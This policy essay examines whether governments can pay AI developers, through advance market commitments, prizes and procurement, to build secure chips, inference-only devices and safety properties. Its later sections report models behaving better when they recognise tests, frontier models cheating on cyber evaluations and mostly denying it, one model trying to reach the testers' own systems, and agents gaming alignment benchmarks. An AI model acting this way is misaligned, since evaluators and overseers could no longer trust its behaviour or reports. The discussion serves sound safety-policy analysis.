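Britain also runs a scheme that pays for development instead of finished products. Sovereign AI launched its R&D Procurement Scheme in August 2026 with up to £100 million for UK-registered start-ups and small and medium-sized companies. According to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026), the scheme covers work before a product is ready for sale, such as building and testing a prototype. Companies keep the intellectual property, and those short of cash may be able to get some of the money upfront.

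| | AMC for AI chips | R&D Procurement Scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | £150 million, originally £100 million | £180 million, originally £100 million |
| What the government buys | Inference chips that beat existing hardware | Development and testing of new AI tools |
| Who can bid | No stated requirement to be British | UK-registered start-ups and small and medium-sized companies |
| Size of contracts | £49 million on average | Mostly £1 million to £3 million |
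| Awards by early December 2026 | Fractile, OLIX and Lumai | Arondite and Doubleword |

On 2 December the government made the first two awards from what it was by then describing as a £180 million programme. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), Arondite received £3.1 million to help the armed forces switch between AI models from different suppliers. Doubleword received £2 million for an 18-month project that aims to halve the government's cost of running AI models. This is push funding, so the government pays even if Doubleword misses that target. Wraight's *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (2026) reported that a second round would open on 7 December.

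One of the scheme's four original themes concerns safety. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* invites companies to find ways to assess and reduce the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Proposals could include better monitoring and controls, with preference given to solutions that many organisations can adopt. Neither of the first two awards was for this theme.

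It makes sense that the two schemes differ. The government knew how to compare chips, so it could ask for one that outperforms existing ones. It asked for "evidence-based" ways to manage the risks of agents because companies still had to help work out what a good solution would look like. An AMC would therefore have been premature. If the projects produce a reliable test, the government could later use it as the target specification for an AMC.

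### Is the sum too small?

Liz Kendall, the minister who announced the AMC, admitted that £100 million "sounds small compared to the billions being spent" in the United States and China, but argued that Britain could still show leadership in areas where it was strong. The larger sum is also small next to what private investors have given the winners. OLIX had raised $220 million in one round earlier in 2026, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. Fractile raised £165 million in May, and EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026) reported that its November round valued the company at more than £5 billion. The November round alone raised over three times the combined value of the AMC contracts.

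These figures weaken the case that the AMC made the chips possible, at least for Fractile and OLIX. Both had raised plenty of money before the government announced the winners. Investors already knew that the government planned to buy chips like theirs, and may have counted on an order, but a company worth £5 billion must expect to sell to customers that need far more chips than a British research computer does.

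A modest order can still be valuable if it leads to bigger ones. In another part of her thesis, Cioaca used stock market reactions to estimate that a US government research contract was worth, on average, 19 times its own potential revenue to the company that won it. Investors apparently expected profitable production contracts to follow. But *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) found that only 7.5 percent of companies ever received a contract in the most valuable quarter. The link to later production contracts held only for companies that were large or did their own manufacturing, and only when the later contracts were awarded without competition.

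The British winners are young companies, and leading-edge chip factories are concentrated abroad. The obvious follow-on order is the £250 million procurement, but the government has not reserved it for them. Their best hope of a much larger market is selling to private data centres once those customers have seen the chips work, which they will not be able to do in the new supercomputer until 2028.

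## How much money it would take to change what a frontier developer builds

A company compares a government's offer with the cost of one project, including what its staff and computers could have earned on something else, rather than with its total revenue. Britain's £150 million could therefore influence what a company builds, even though it is tiny beside the sums AI companies raise.

### When a developer would accept

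Suppose a government promises to pay A for an AI system with a certain property. The developer spends C on the project directly. It also gives up O, the profit that the same staff and computing power would have earned on other work. If the system meets the standard, which has probability p, the developer collects A from the government and earns V from its other customers. A developer that cares only about its average profit will accept if

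p(A + V) ≥ C + O

Say the direct cost is $100 million, the forgone profit is $300 million and the chance of qualifying is 0.5. A success then has to bring in $800 million, because half of that covers the $400 million total cost. If other customers supply $150 million, the government must promise at least $650 million, more than six times what the developer spends directly. (If customers would buy the product even when it failed the government's test, the developer could count on the whole $150 million, and a promise of $500 million would be enough.)

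If other customers would pay $900 million, the developer expects to receive $450 million from them, which is more than its $400 million in costs. It will do the project anyway, so any government payment buys nothing extra. In the table, only the commercial value changes, while the costs and chance of success stay the same.

| Commercial value V | Smallest promise that changes the decision |
|---|---|
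| −$100 million (the property drives customers away) | $900 million |
| Zero | $800 million |
| $150 million | $650 million |
| $600 million | $200 million |
| $750 million | $50 million |
| $900 million | None, because the developer acts anyway |

The cheapest projects for a government to bring about are those the developer had almost decided to do. A government is also most likely to waste money on these projects, since a small error in estimating V means it pays for something the developer was already going to build.

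The developer knows V better than the government does and has a reason to understate it. Suppose the government thinks V is equally likely to be $150 million or $900 million, and offers $650 million so that the developer will try in either case. The developer succeeds half the time, so the government spends $325 million on average. But only half of the attempts happen because of the offer, so the government spends $1.3 billion for each success it actually caused.

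Even investors have trouble getting reliable revenue figures. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. A government department trying to estimate the value of a single feature would have even less information.

### Developers' finances and public budgets

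Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing showed $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of the year and $122 billion in cash and short-term investments (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). The third-quarter results it added a week later showed $17 billion of revenue, $146.6 billion in available funds including a credit line, and $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Anthropic raised another $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

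OpenAI has less revenue and loses much more money. Its third-quarter revenue was US$10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and Landymore puts its operating loss at $10.9 billion. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that its planned spending on computing grew from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July.

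Google's parent Alphabet is far larger than either, though most of its revenue comes from search and other services. The table takes Alphabet's results from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) and the commitments from Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). The last column divides $200 million by each company's average revenue per hour.

| | Revenue, July–September 2026 | Operating result | Future spending | Time to take in $200 million |
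|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | $895 billion committed | 26 hours |
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion | $856 billion planned for computing | 44 hours |
| Alphabet | $127.6 billion | +$40.6 billion | $1.08 trillion committed | 3.5 hours |

In mid-2025, the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The companies could not count on receiving that much, because the $200 million was a limit and the Pentagon had not promised to spend it.

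Other federal sums are larger. In a May 2026 letter to congressional leaders, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, cited a news report that the White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI. That is about half of Anthropic's revenue for one quarter. According to Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026), Alphabet spent almost six times that $9 billion on data centers and other capital projects between July and September.

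The vaccine commitments had to compete with much smaller sums. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in the malaria proposal's $3 billion every 16 days. V was also close to zero for a malaria vaccine, so the sponsors had little reason to fear paying for something companies would have made anyway. A frontier developer, by contrast, has more profitable uses for its staff, and many things a government might ask for already have some customers.

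### What the developer gives up

The condition for accepting does not include the company's total revenue. A company with $17 billion in quarterly sales can still gain from a project that earns it $50 million. Anthropic has reason to look after customers of about that size, since only about 250 of its customers bring in more than $10 million a year each, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A company's size matters mainly because it tends to raise O, and because even a small project takes up some of the managers' time.

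One way to estimate O is from a developer's sales per dollar of computing. Tully calculates that Anthropic had $11.6 billion in sales in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or about $2.08 in sales for each dollar spent. If the company moved $100 million worth of computing to a government project, it might lose $208 million in sales. It would still have to pay for the computers, since 70 percent of its main infrastructure contracts by value cannot be cancelled.

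This is only a rough guide, because a sensible company would divert its least valuable capacity first, and some of its computers do research instead of serving customers. Published accounts of Anthropic's filing disagree on how much it spends on research computing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) gives $8.945 billion for all computing and infrastructure.

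The developer could also rent replacement computers, which would cap its loss if any were available. If replacing the diverted capacity cost $150 million, the developer would pay that and keep the $208 million in sales. But replacements are expensive. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter. It told investors that this capacity cost "significantly more" than capacity secured years ahead, and gave the expense as a main reason for its operating loss.

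Skilled staff are harder to replace. The people who could build a new safety property may be the ones a developer most wants working on its next model, and it cannot hire another such team for just six months. None of the published accounts estimate this cost, though it may be the largest part of O.

The forgone profit, O, can also grow while a commitment is running. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year. If O in the earlier example tripled to $900 million, the government would have to promise $1.85 billion instead of $650 million. A commitment to frontier developers would therefore need a shorter term than the pneumococcal vaccine commitment, or a payment that rises on a schedule set at the start.

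Anthropic has enough cash to fund its research without government money in advance, so in that respect payment on results suits it well. It could also pay for most safety properties today if it wanted them enough. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) argues that the company played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety, and notes that it will not slow the development of frontier models on its own. Companies write prospectuses to attract investors, so the filing may understate what Anthropic's managers would do for safety. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. If its managers value a property for its own sake, that value belongs in V. They would accept a smaller payment, but they would also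 be more likely to act without one.

OpenAI may value guaranteed income more because it expects to spend its cash quickly. 龙 (2026) reports in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* that the company held more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March and expected to use up $25 billion of cash in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. That spending also gives it more reason to keep its best people on products that will bring in money soon.

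### Which targets lack customers

The first premise of the argument for steering developers is that the desired product lacks private demand, which is true of some AI targets but plainly false of others.

| Target | Example | Who already pays for it | What a promise would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | A better coding model | Almost every large customer | Usually nothing |
| Security and reliability | Protection against model theft, fewer serious mistakes | Customers and the developer, up to what they would lose themselves | Protection above that level |
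| Protection of outsiders | Refusing to help a user build a weapon | Almost nobody, though laws and reputation give developers some reason | Often a lot, but at a high price |

Demand is strongest for general capability. According to Kahn, about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, for tasks such as coding and accounting. A government that promised to buy a better coding model would be offering money for what every frontier developer is already trying to make. But it could be the only customer for a narrow version, such as a model adapted to its own classified computers, and a promise to buy that could change what a developer builds.

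Customers pay for security and reliability when failures would hurt them. Most of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, so the company loses sales quickly if its models disappoint. Mowshowitz attributes part of Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown to data retention problems with its Fable model and to users' dislike of several versions of Opus. Developers therefore have good commercial reasons to fix many faults without a subsidy.

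Those reasons don't extend to harm that falls on other people. Suppose that theft of a model would cost its developer $2 billion and other people $10 billion, and that a $300 million security measure would lower the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. The measure would be worth $1.2 billion to everyone, including the developer, but only $200 million to the developer alone, so the developer wouldn't buy it. A payment of $100 million would be enough to change that decision. If the measure cost $150 million, the developer would already have reason to buy it, and the payment would be wasted.

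A commitment for security should therefore pay only for protection beyond what the developer would have chosen anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell what that baseline is, and it rises as the models become more valuable to steal. A standard that was demanding when the government wrote it could become normal practice before anyone collected the money.

Protecting outsiders is closest to the vaccine case, because few customers pay for it. A business gains almost nothing when its AI supplier stops a stranger from misusing the same model, and it may lose something if the safeguards also block its own legitimate requests, which would make V negative. A government can therefore be fairly confident that its money is causing the work, but it has to supply most of the reward. Unlike the parents in poor countries who wanted the vaccine, the users whom a misuse safeguard is meant to stop will try to get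 around it.

### Could a modest fund still work?

The strongest case for a modest fund is that the developer will build the model anyway, so the government has to cover only the safety tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance of a safer system compared with an otherwise equal one. Suppose a better record of what a model does requires $20 million of work and $20 million of forgone profit, has a 0.8 chance of qualifying and attracts $10 million of business. A promise of $40 million is then enough. Paying five developers that amount would cost $200 million, the ceiling of one Pentagon contract.

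The sum is that small only because the property does not make the product worse. If a safeguard made Anthropic's models slightly less attractive and reduced its sales by 1 percent, the company would lose about $680 million a year at its third-quarter pace, minus any savings on computing. It could not easily recover this by raising prices, because OpenAI has been cutting its own aggressively. Nolan reports that lower prices and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A modest fund therefore looks much more promising for protections around a model, such as defences against theft, than for changes that make the model slower or less useful.

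Like the sponsors of the pneumococcal vaccine, the government would also struggle to learn the true cost, which developers have every reason to exaggerate.

A fund could instead target specialist suppliers, which have fewer profitable alternatives. In the original example, a security company with the same direct cost and sales, but only $20 million of forgone profit, would need a promise of $90 million, compared with $650 million for the frontier developer. The security company is also more likely to need the money. Contracts of a few million pounds already attract start-ups to Britain's R&D Procurement Scheme, but a frontier developer might not even consider contracts of that size.

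But a specialist's product protects nobody until a developer installs it. The developer has to give the supplier access to closely guarded systems and assign its own engineers to the work, so it still forgoes some profit. The government could address this by paying for each installation and asking the developer to contribute a small share. As with the vaccine co-payment, the government would then pay nothing for a tool that no developer wanted.

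The government would need to promise the least money if other customers copied its standard. If banks and hospitals began asking for the same property, V might rise from $150 million to $600 million, and the promise needed would fall from $650 million to $200 million. Frontier's vetting helped the carbon removal company Vaulted in a similar way. Large customers are also few enough to have some influence. Anthropic's top 250 or so customers together pay it at least $2.5 billion a year, and they can switch to another developer.

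Companies would adopt a government standard much more readily if it protected their own data than if it protected strangers, so this route is likely to work best for security and reliability, where some private demand already exists. It is likely to work worst for the properties that most need government support. If many customers would adopt the standard without a subsidy, the government only needs to write it and apply it to its own purchases.

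### Buying computing power and AI services in advance

Some people have proposed that governments guarantee demand for computing power. In early November 2025 an OpenAI executive suggested that the government might help finance AI infrastructure. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" (Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025)). Hours earlier the White House's AI chief, David Sacks, had ruled out a federal bailout for AI, according to Tom's Hardware (2025).

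The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* quotes Altman's call for a "strategic national reserve of computing power". He wanted governments to build and own such reserves while the market decided which private companies succeeded (CiOL, 2025). He could also imagine governments agreeing to take large amounts of computing power and deciding how to use it, which would be a form of advance purchase. He thought low-interest government loans could help pay for public facilities and that the benefits should stay with the public (The Decoder, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman expects to hit $20 billion in annual revenue*, 2025).

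OpenAI returned to the idea in Lehane's letter to Congress. He compared a supply of "strategic compute" to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the US government's store of oil for shortages. He argued that the government should secure its future computing power now, because new data centers take much longer to build than new models. His example was the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which was already in place when OpenAI's o3 model became available for national security research. He did not name a sum or say what kind of contract the government should use.

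A reserve could be useful in an emergency, but by itself it would not steer developers, who already compete for the same chips and data centers. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone expects to pay $69.8 billion on its commitments in the 12 months from September 2026. A government order would add to this demand and might raise prices for everyone, without changing what any company builds. OpenAI has an interest in the proposal because it sells models that would run on the government's computers.

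The government could gain some influence by deciding who uses the reserve. For example, it might offer computing time to any developer whose model met a safety standard. The offer would work like the payment A. Because replacement capacity is so expensive at short notice, the time could be worth more to the developer than the government paid for it. Neither Altman nor Lehane proposed such a condition.

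Buying AI services in advance gives a government something else to bargain with. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering business customers lower prices if they commit to spending a minimum amount over several years. Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June 2026, while most of its computing bills were fixed, so it had reason to give discounts in exchange for guaranteed revenue.

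A government that already expected to spend $2 billion on AI services could commit to spending it all with one supplier and ask for a safety property instead of a discount. If the discount would have been 10 percent, the government could bargain with up to $200 million without needing a separate fund. Taxpayers would still bear the cost, because the government would be giving up that saving. It would also be tied to that supplier, even if another company later offered a safer model.

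## Which AI capabilities and safety properties a contract could specify

Even a government with enough money to change a developer's plans has to specify what it will pay for, and the target has to meet three conditions. Someone other than the developer must be able to measure it before the government pays. The test must be hard to pass without delivering the benefit. And the government must still want the product when it arrives, possibly years later.

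A product can pass a good test and still go unused if the buyer's needs change. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own software. It scored entries on ratings that contestants had never seen, so they couldn't memorise the answers. A team won in 2009. Netflix used two methods from an earlier stage of the contest but never put the full winning system into service, because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work and the business was moving to streaming.

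Precise standards are easier to enforce than vague ones, but they go out of date sooner and are easier for suppliers to game. A vague standard lets the sponsor refuse a useless product, but also a good one. Capabilities usually suit precise standards better than safety properties do. Britain can measure how fast its AI chips run, for example, but nobody has a similarly precise way to measure honesty.

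### What strong pay does to unmeasured work

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that tying pay closely to performance on tasks an employer can measure draws effort away from tasks the employer can't measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for instance, may stop teaching material the test doesn't cover.

Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers. Some protect its models from theft, and the others look for signs that the models deceive people. A tester can measure protection against theft much more easily than the detection of deception. Each group produces a benefit of ten times the square root of its size, so each extra person adds less than the one before. The developer values the two kinds of work equally at first, so it assigns 50 people to each. A government commitment then triples its reward for protection against theft, and the developer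 moves 40 people to that work, leaving 10 to look for deception.

| | Researchers on theft | Researchers on deception | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 50 | 50 | 141 |
| Commitment for theft protection | 90 | 10 | 126 |

The government has paid for more protection against theft but has reduced safety overall. The developer would have to hire another 25 researchers to restore the original benefit.

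The loss is smaller if the two kinds of work help each other, as they might if better records of a model's activity made both theft and deception easier to detect. A smaller bonus for the measured work also does less damage. If the unmeasured work matters enough, and the developer would do some of it anyway, fixed funding can be better than any bonus. Another remedy is to give the measured task to a separate supplier whose staff would not have studied deception anyway. This is another reason to pay specialist security companies instead of frontier developers where possible.

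The same diversion can affect a whole field. Delaney warns in *AI safety prizes* that a large prize may pull researchers away from more important work.

Training an AI model to improve one score can have similar side effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Improvements on a single benchmark did not carry over to other tests. The agents therefore had to improve three to five benchmarks at once and were scored by the geometric mean of their improvements, which is zero if any benchmark shows none. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap to a perfect score on one test and none of it on another would have an ordinary average of 40 percent but a geometric mean of zero.

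With this scoring, the best methods also improved results on a hidden benchmark for all ten faults. But the models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases. In five of them, the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points, though each of those drops was within the margin of error. Still, if the ten results were independent and each score was as likely to rise as to fall, all ten would fall only about one time in a thousand. The experiment's safeguard rejected a method only if a score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points, so a contract with the same safeguard would have paid for all ten.

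### Six candidate targets

The table applies the three conditions to targets that a sponsor might choose.

| Target | What a tester could measure | How a product could pass without the benefit | What could make the standard outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security | Whether attackers can alter a chip without leaving a trace | It resists only the attacks in the test | New attacks and new chip designs |
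| Protection of models from theft | Whether hired attackers can copy a dummy model | The developer secures only the system under test | More capable AI attackers |
| Compute verification | Whether a device reports or blocks a forbidden training run | It recognises only familiar ways of training | New training methods |
| Defensive cybersecurity tools | How many hidden flaws a tool finds, and how many false alarms it raises | It finds only the kinds of flaw in the test | Attackers change their methods |
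| Interpretability, or explaining how a model works inside | Whether a method finds a behaviour that the tester has hidden in a model | It finds planted behaviours but misses natural ones | Researchers abandon the approach |
| Alignment, or making a model pursue the goals people intend | How often the model misbehaves in tests | The model behaves well only when it recognises a test | Models recognise more tests |

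Hardware is the most promising choice because a chip, unlike a frontier model, doesn't reason about whether someone is testing it. A chip can still have a hidden flaw.

### Secure chips and devices that verify computing

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, proposed enforcing US export rules through AI chips themselves. A protected module on each chip would check that the chip's software was genuine and up to date. It could also require a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically. If a smuggler sold the chip to a banned customer, the regulator could let the licence lapse and the chip would stop working. Chips could also prove how much computing a training run had used without revealing the model or its data.

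Many chips already have parts of this system, but their makers seldom designed those parts to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. The protection a chip needs depends on whether its owner is mostly cooperative, cheats in secret or attacks it openly. If inspectors can visit occasionally, a tamper-evident chip, which keeps permanent traces of interference, may be enough. Otherwise the chip would have to be close to tamper-proof. A contract for a secure chip would therefore need to describe the attacker it must withstand. CNAS estimated that leading companies could solve the main technical problems in 18 months to four years.

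The report recommended "advance export market commitments", in which the US Commerce Department would promise chip companies access to foreign markets in return for specified security features. For example, the department might relax its presumption against licences for lower-risk customers in China, or agree not to extend export controls to more countries. The government would spend no money, because the reward would be sales that its own rules would otherwise block.

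Foreign customers already want the chips, so the government would not have to create demand as the vaccine sponsors did. A company that expected $1 billion of extra profit from an open market would have reason to spend almost that much on the required features. But if the features failed, powerful chips would reach the users the controls were meant to stop. The government also cannot guarantee export policy the way a sponsor can guarantee payment by putting money in escrow, so a later administration could close the market after companies had redesigned their chips.

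CNAS suggested introducing the features in stages, with export licences for riskier places as the chips proved reliable. It also proposed a public prize for finding security flaws in existing chips. Such a prize would work well alongside an AMC, because it would pay outsiders to show that a product fails.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, prefers to start with push funding. It proposes spending about $30 million over three years to develop verification hardware that could be added to AI chips. A separate processor would check claims about how a chip was used, and a sealed case would erase the secrets stored inside and disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor would sit on the chip's data path so that its checks would not depend on the other hardware being trustworthy, and its software could be updated securely. IFP argues that no existing company has the skills,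 money and incentives to build this. It wants an open design that outside researchers can inspect for weaknesses, whereas companies competing for a prize have reason to keep their work secret.

Delaney calls compute verification "likely the most promising category" for pull funding in AI safety, because people know what would help and can describe it in detail. The essay suggests an AMC for a set number of devices that would convert data centres to inference only, so they could run trained models but not train new ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had argued for such conversions, which could let countries that had agreed to limit training keep using AI. Alternatively, a sponsor could offer a prize for one working prototype that met cost and quality targets.

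Grants could pay for the early research, then a prize could reward the best prototype, and then an AMC could pay companies to manufacture it.

### Theft protection and defensive tools

Model theft is too rare for the parties to a contract to measure its risk directly. Suppose a safeguard would cut a developer's risk of theft from 10 percent a year to 8 percent. By the usual statistical standards, confirming this would require more than 3,000 developer-years with the safeguard and as many without it. With about five frontier developers, collecting that much data would take centuries.

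A sponsor could instead pay for any cheap security measure that independent forecasters judged to reduce the risk by a set percentage. This would leave the choice of technology to suppliers, as the malaria vaccine proposal did. But a supplier would be paid for persuading forecasters, and it might take decades to learn whether they were right. Before announcing the offer, the sponsor could ask experts to list valuable outcomes and divide play money among those outcomes according to their value.

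Hiring attackers to steal a dummy model gives a quicker answer, but only about attackers as strong as the ones hired. In late 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether AI models could break into a simulated company network. The network had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted route in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

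GPT-5.6 Sol was still among the leading models in August. A contract that paid that month for a network able to keep it out might have paid for one that failed the same test against a new attacker by December. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary users might not be able to repeat the attacks, but someone who stole a model could also turn off its safeguards.

The same kind of network could be used to test defensive tools. A tester would install a tool and count how many attacks still succeeded. Twelve attempts are too few for a strong guarantee, because even if the tool stopped all 12, the true success rate of such attacks could plausibly be as high as 22 percent. The tester would need about 300 failed attacks in a row to be confident that the rate was below 1 percent.

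Defensive tools already have many paying customers, so an advance market commitment would add the most if it covered users who can't afford good protection, such as small hospitals or the volunteers who maintain free software.

### Interpretability and alignment

Contests can work for narrow problems in interpretability. Delaney cites a $50,000 contest, run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, to find a hidden trigger in a model. The organisers had planted the trigger, so they could easily check the answers. But a method that finds planted triggers may miss faults that arise naturally in training. The field also changes quickly, so a prize for a particular interpretability method could be irrelevant within a year. Researchers have already lost much of their enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders, a method of breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts.

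AI control, which means preventing harm from a model that may be misaligned, is somewhat easier to specify. In one possible contest, entrants would build a supervisor from a weak model to catch a stronger model's harmful actions. The rules would set a minimum detection rate and a maximum computing budget. The sponsor would also need to limit false alarms, or an entrant could win with a supervisor that blocks every action.

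Delaney doubts that anyone could write a detailed technical standard for alignment itself. One reason is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a vaccine in a trial can't do.

Some evidence suggests that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) draws on Anthropic's audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examined the model's internal activity. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, they linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

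*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2, using a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when the prompt included a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

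Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real cases but recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those. It will misbehave in only 1 percent of tests. Under a contract with a 2 percent limit, the buyer would pay in full for a model that misbehaves in real use at five times that limit.

A test that works today may also fail soon. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that leading Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level in a few months. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that help people oversee AI agents were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

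Models can also cheat without their developer wanting them to. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK's AISI tested for cheating on cyber tasks did so, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts as minimums because its monitor may miss some cases. In one evaluation, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems.

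### When a good test makes the prize unnecessary

Once an alignment problem has a reliable score, AI agents may be able to solve it cheaply. In an experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours at about $4 an hour each, so each fault cost less than $1,000, not counting the cost of training the small models. The agents' best methods beat every idea from 28 experienced researchers, although the researchers could not refine their ideas after seeing results.

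Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a similar result on one well-defined problem. Nine agents closed 97 percent of the gap between a baseline and a model trained on correct answers, at a cost of about $18,000. Such methods may also help with larger models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

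A $50 million prize for solutions like these would mostly reward work that costs little. A sponsor might do better to spend the money on grants to create good tests and on persuading developers to use the solutions in their products.

Good scores still don't guarantee good research. The monitor in the Chen experiment caught 39 attempts to cheat among 1,601 methods, most of which involved repeating a test in the hope of a luckier score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three case studies at Arcadia Impact in which agents often misunderstood the purpose behind a score and sometimes cheated brazenly to raise it. Researchers who read the agents' long technical records often formed the wrong impression. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no agent deliberately sabotages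 the work.

### Could a jury decide instead?

A sponsor who can't write a test can ask experts to judge the results. Delaney considers a grand prize, perhaps of billions of dollars, to be paid only if a varied panel of safety researchers agreed with high confidence that alignment was solved. Delaney prefers smaller rewards because progress will probably come in many steps. One option is an annual prize for the best paper, perhaps limited to researchers outside frontier companies, who have more use for the money.

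Judging research is difficult even for specialists. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked safety researchers to compare proposals for new studies. Their estimated agreement before discussion was 53 percent, close to chance. It reached 77 percent on a final set of 92 pairs of proposals, after the researchers had discussed their disagreements one-on-one and only confident judgements with a clear difference in score had been kept. A real jury would also have to decide the close cases, which losing contestants are most likely to dispute.

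Delaney hopes advanced AI will eventually help judge prizes, but current models are not ready. The best model in the study, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the final pairs, plus or minus about 10 points. A commenter on the *TASTE* post calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models could not search the web. More time might improve both sets of judgments. Juries should find completed research easier to judge than proposals, because they can see whether it worked.

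A reader of Delaney's essay suggested judging contributions with hindsight. For each year, juries would award $10 million to whoever had most helped things go well, and would do so again in each of the next ten years. Covering ten years of contributions would take 100 awards and cost $1 billion. Later juries would know more about what had mattered, but a company could not predict what they would reward. Because the proposal has no stated standard, it is a prize for past work rather than an AMC.

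Waiting might also save the sponsor money. Delaney suggests that a donor whose investments grow quickly could get more than twice as much from paying prizes later as from paying grants now. But if researchers could earn the same returns, they would discount the later prize by the same amount. For example, if their money doubled every year, they would value £2 million next year the same as £1 million today.

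### A draft specification for a secure inference device

The inference-only device is the easiest of these targets to turn into a contract. The draft below uses invented numbers and assumes a government will buy the devices for its own data centres and as a reserve for a future agreement to limit training.

| Term | Draft provision |
|---|---|
| Product | A unit that fits a standard server with eight AI chips, lets it run trained models and stops it from training new ones |
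| Performance threshold | At least 95 percent of normal speed when running models, and at most 1 percent of normal speed on 50 training methods, 20 of which stay secret until the test |
| Security threshold | Two teams of attackers, each with $2 million, six months and 50 units, fail to restore training or open a unit without leaving a trace |
| Production check | No failures among 300 units that the tester picks at random |
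| Independent tester | A laboratory named at signing and a second in reserve, neither with a financial interest in a supplier |
| Price | $11,000 per unit |
| Quantity | 20,000 units, divided equally among suppliers that qualify |
| Retest | Every year and after each software update, with no more than three attempts for any design |
| Expiry | Suppliers must qualify by the end of 2030 and deliver by the end of 2032 |

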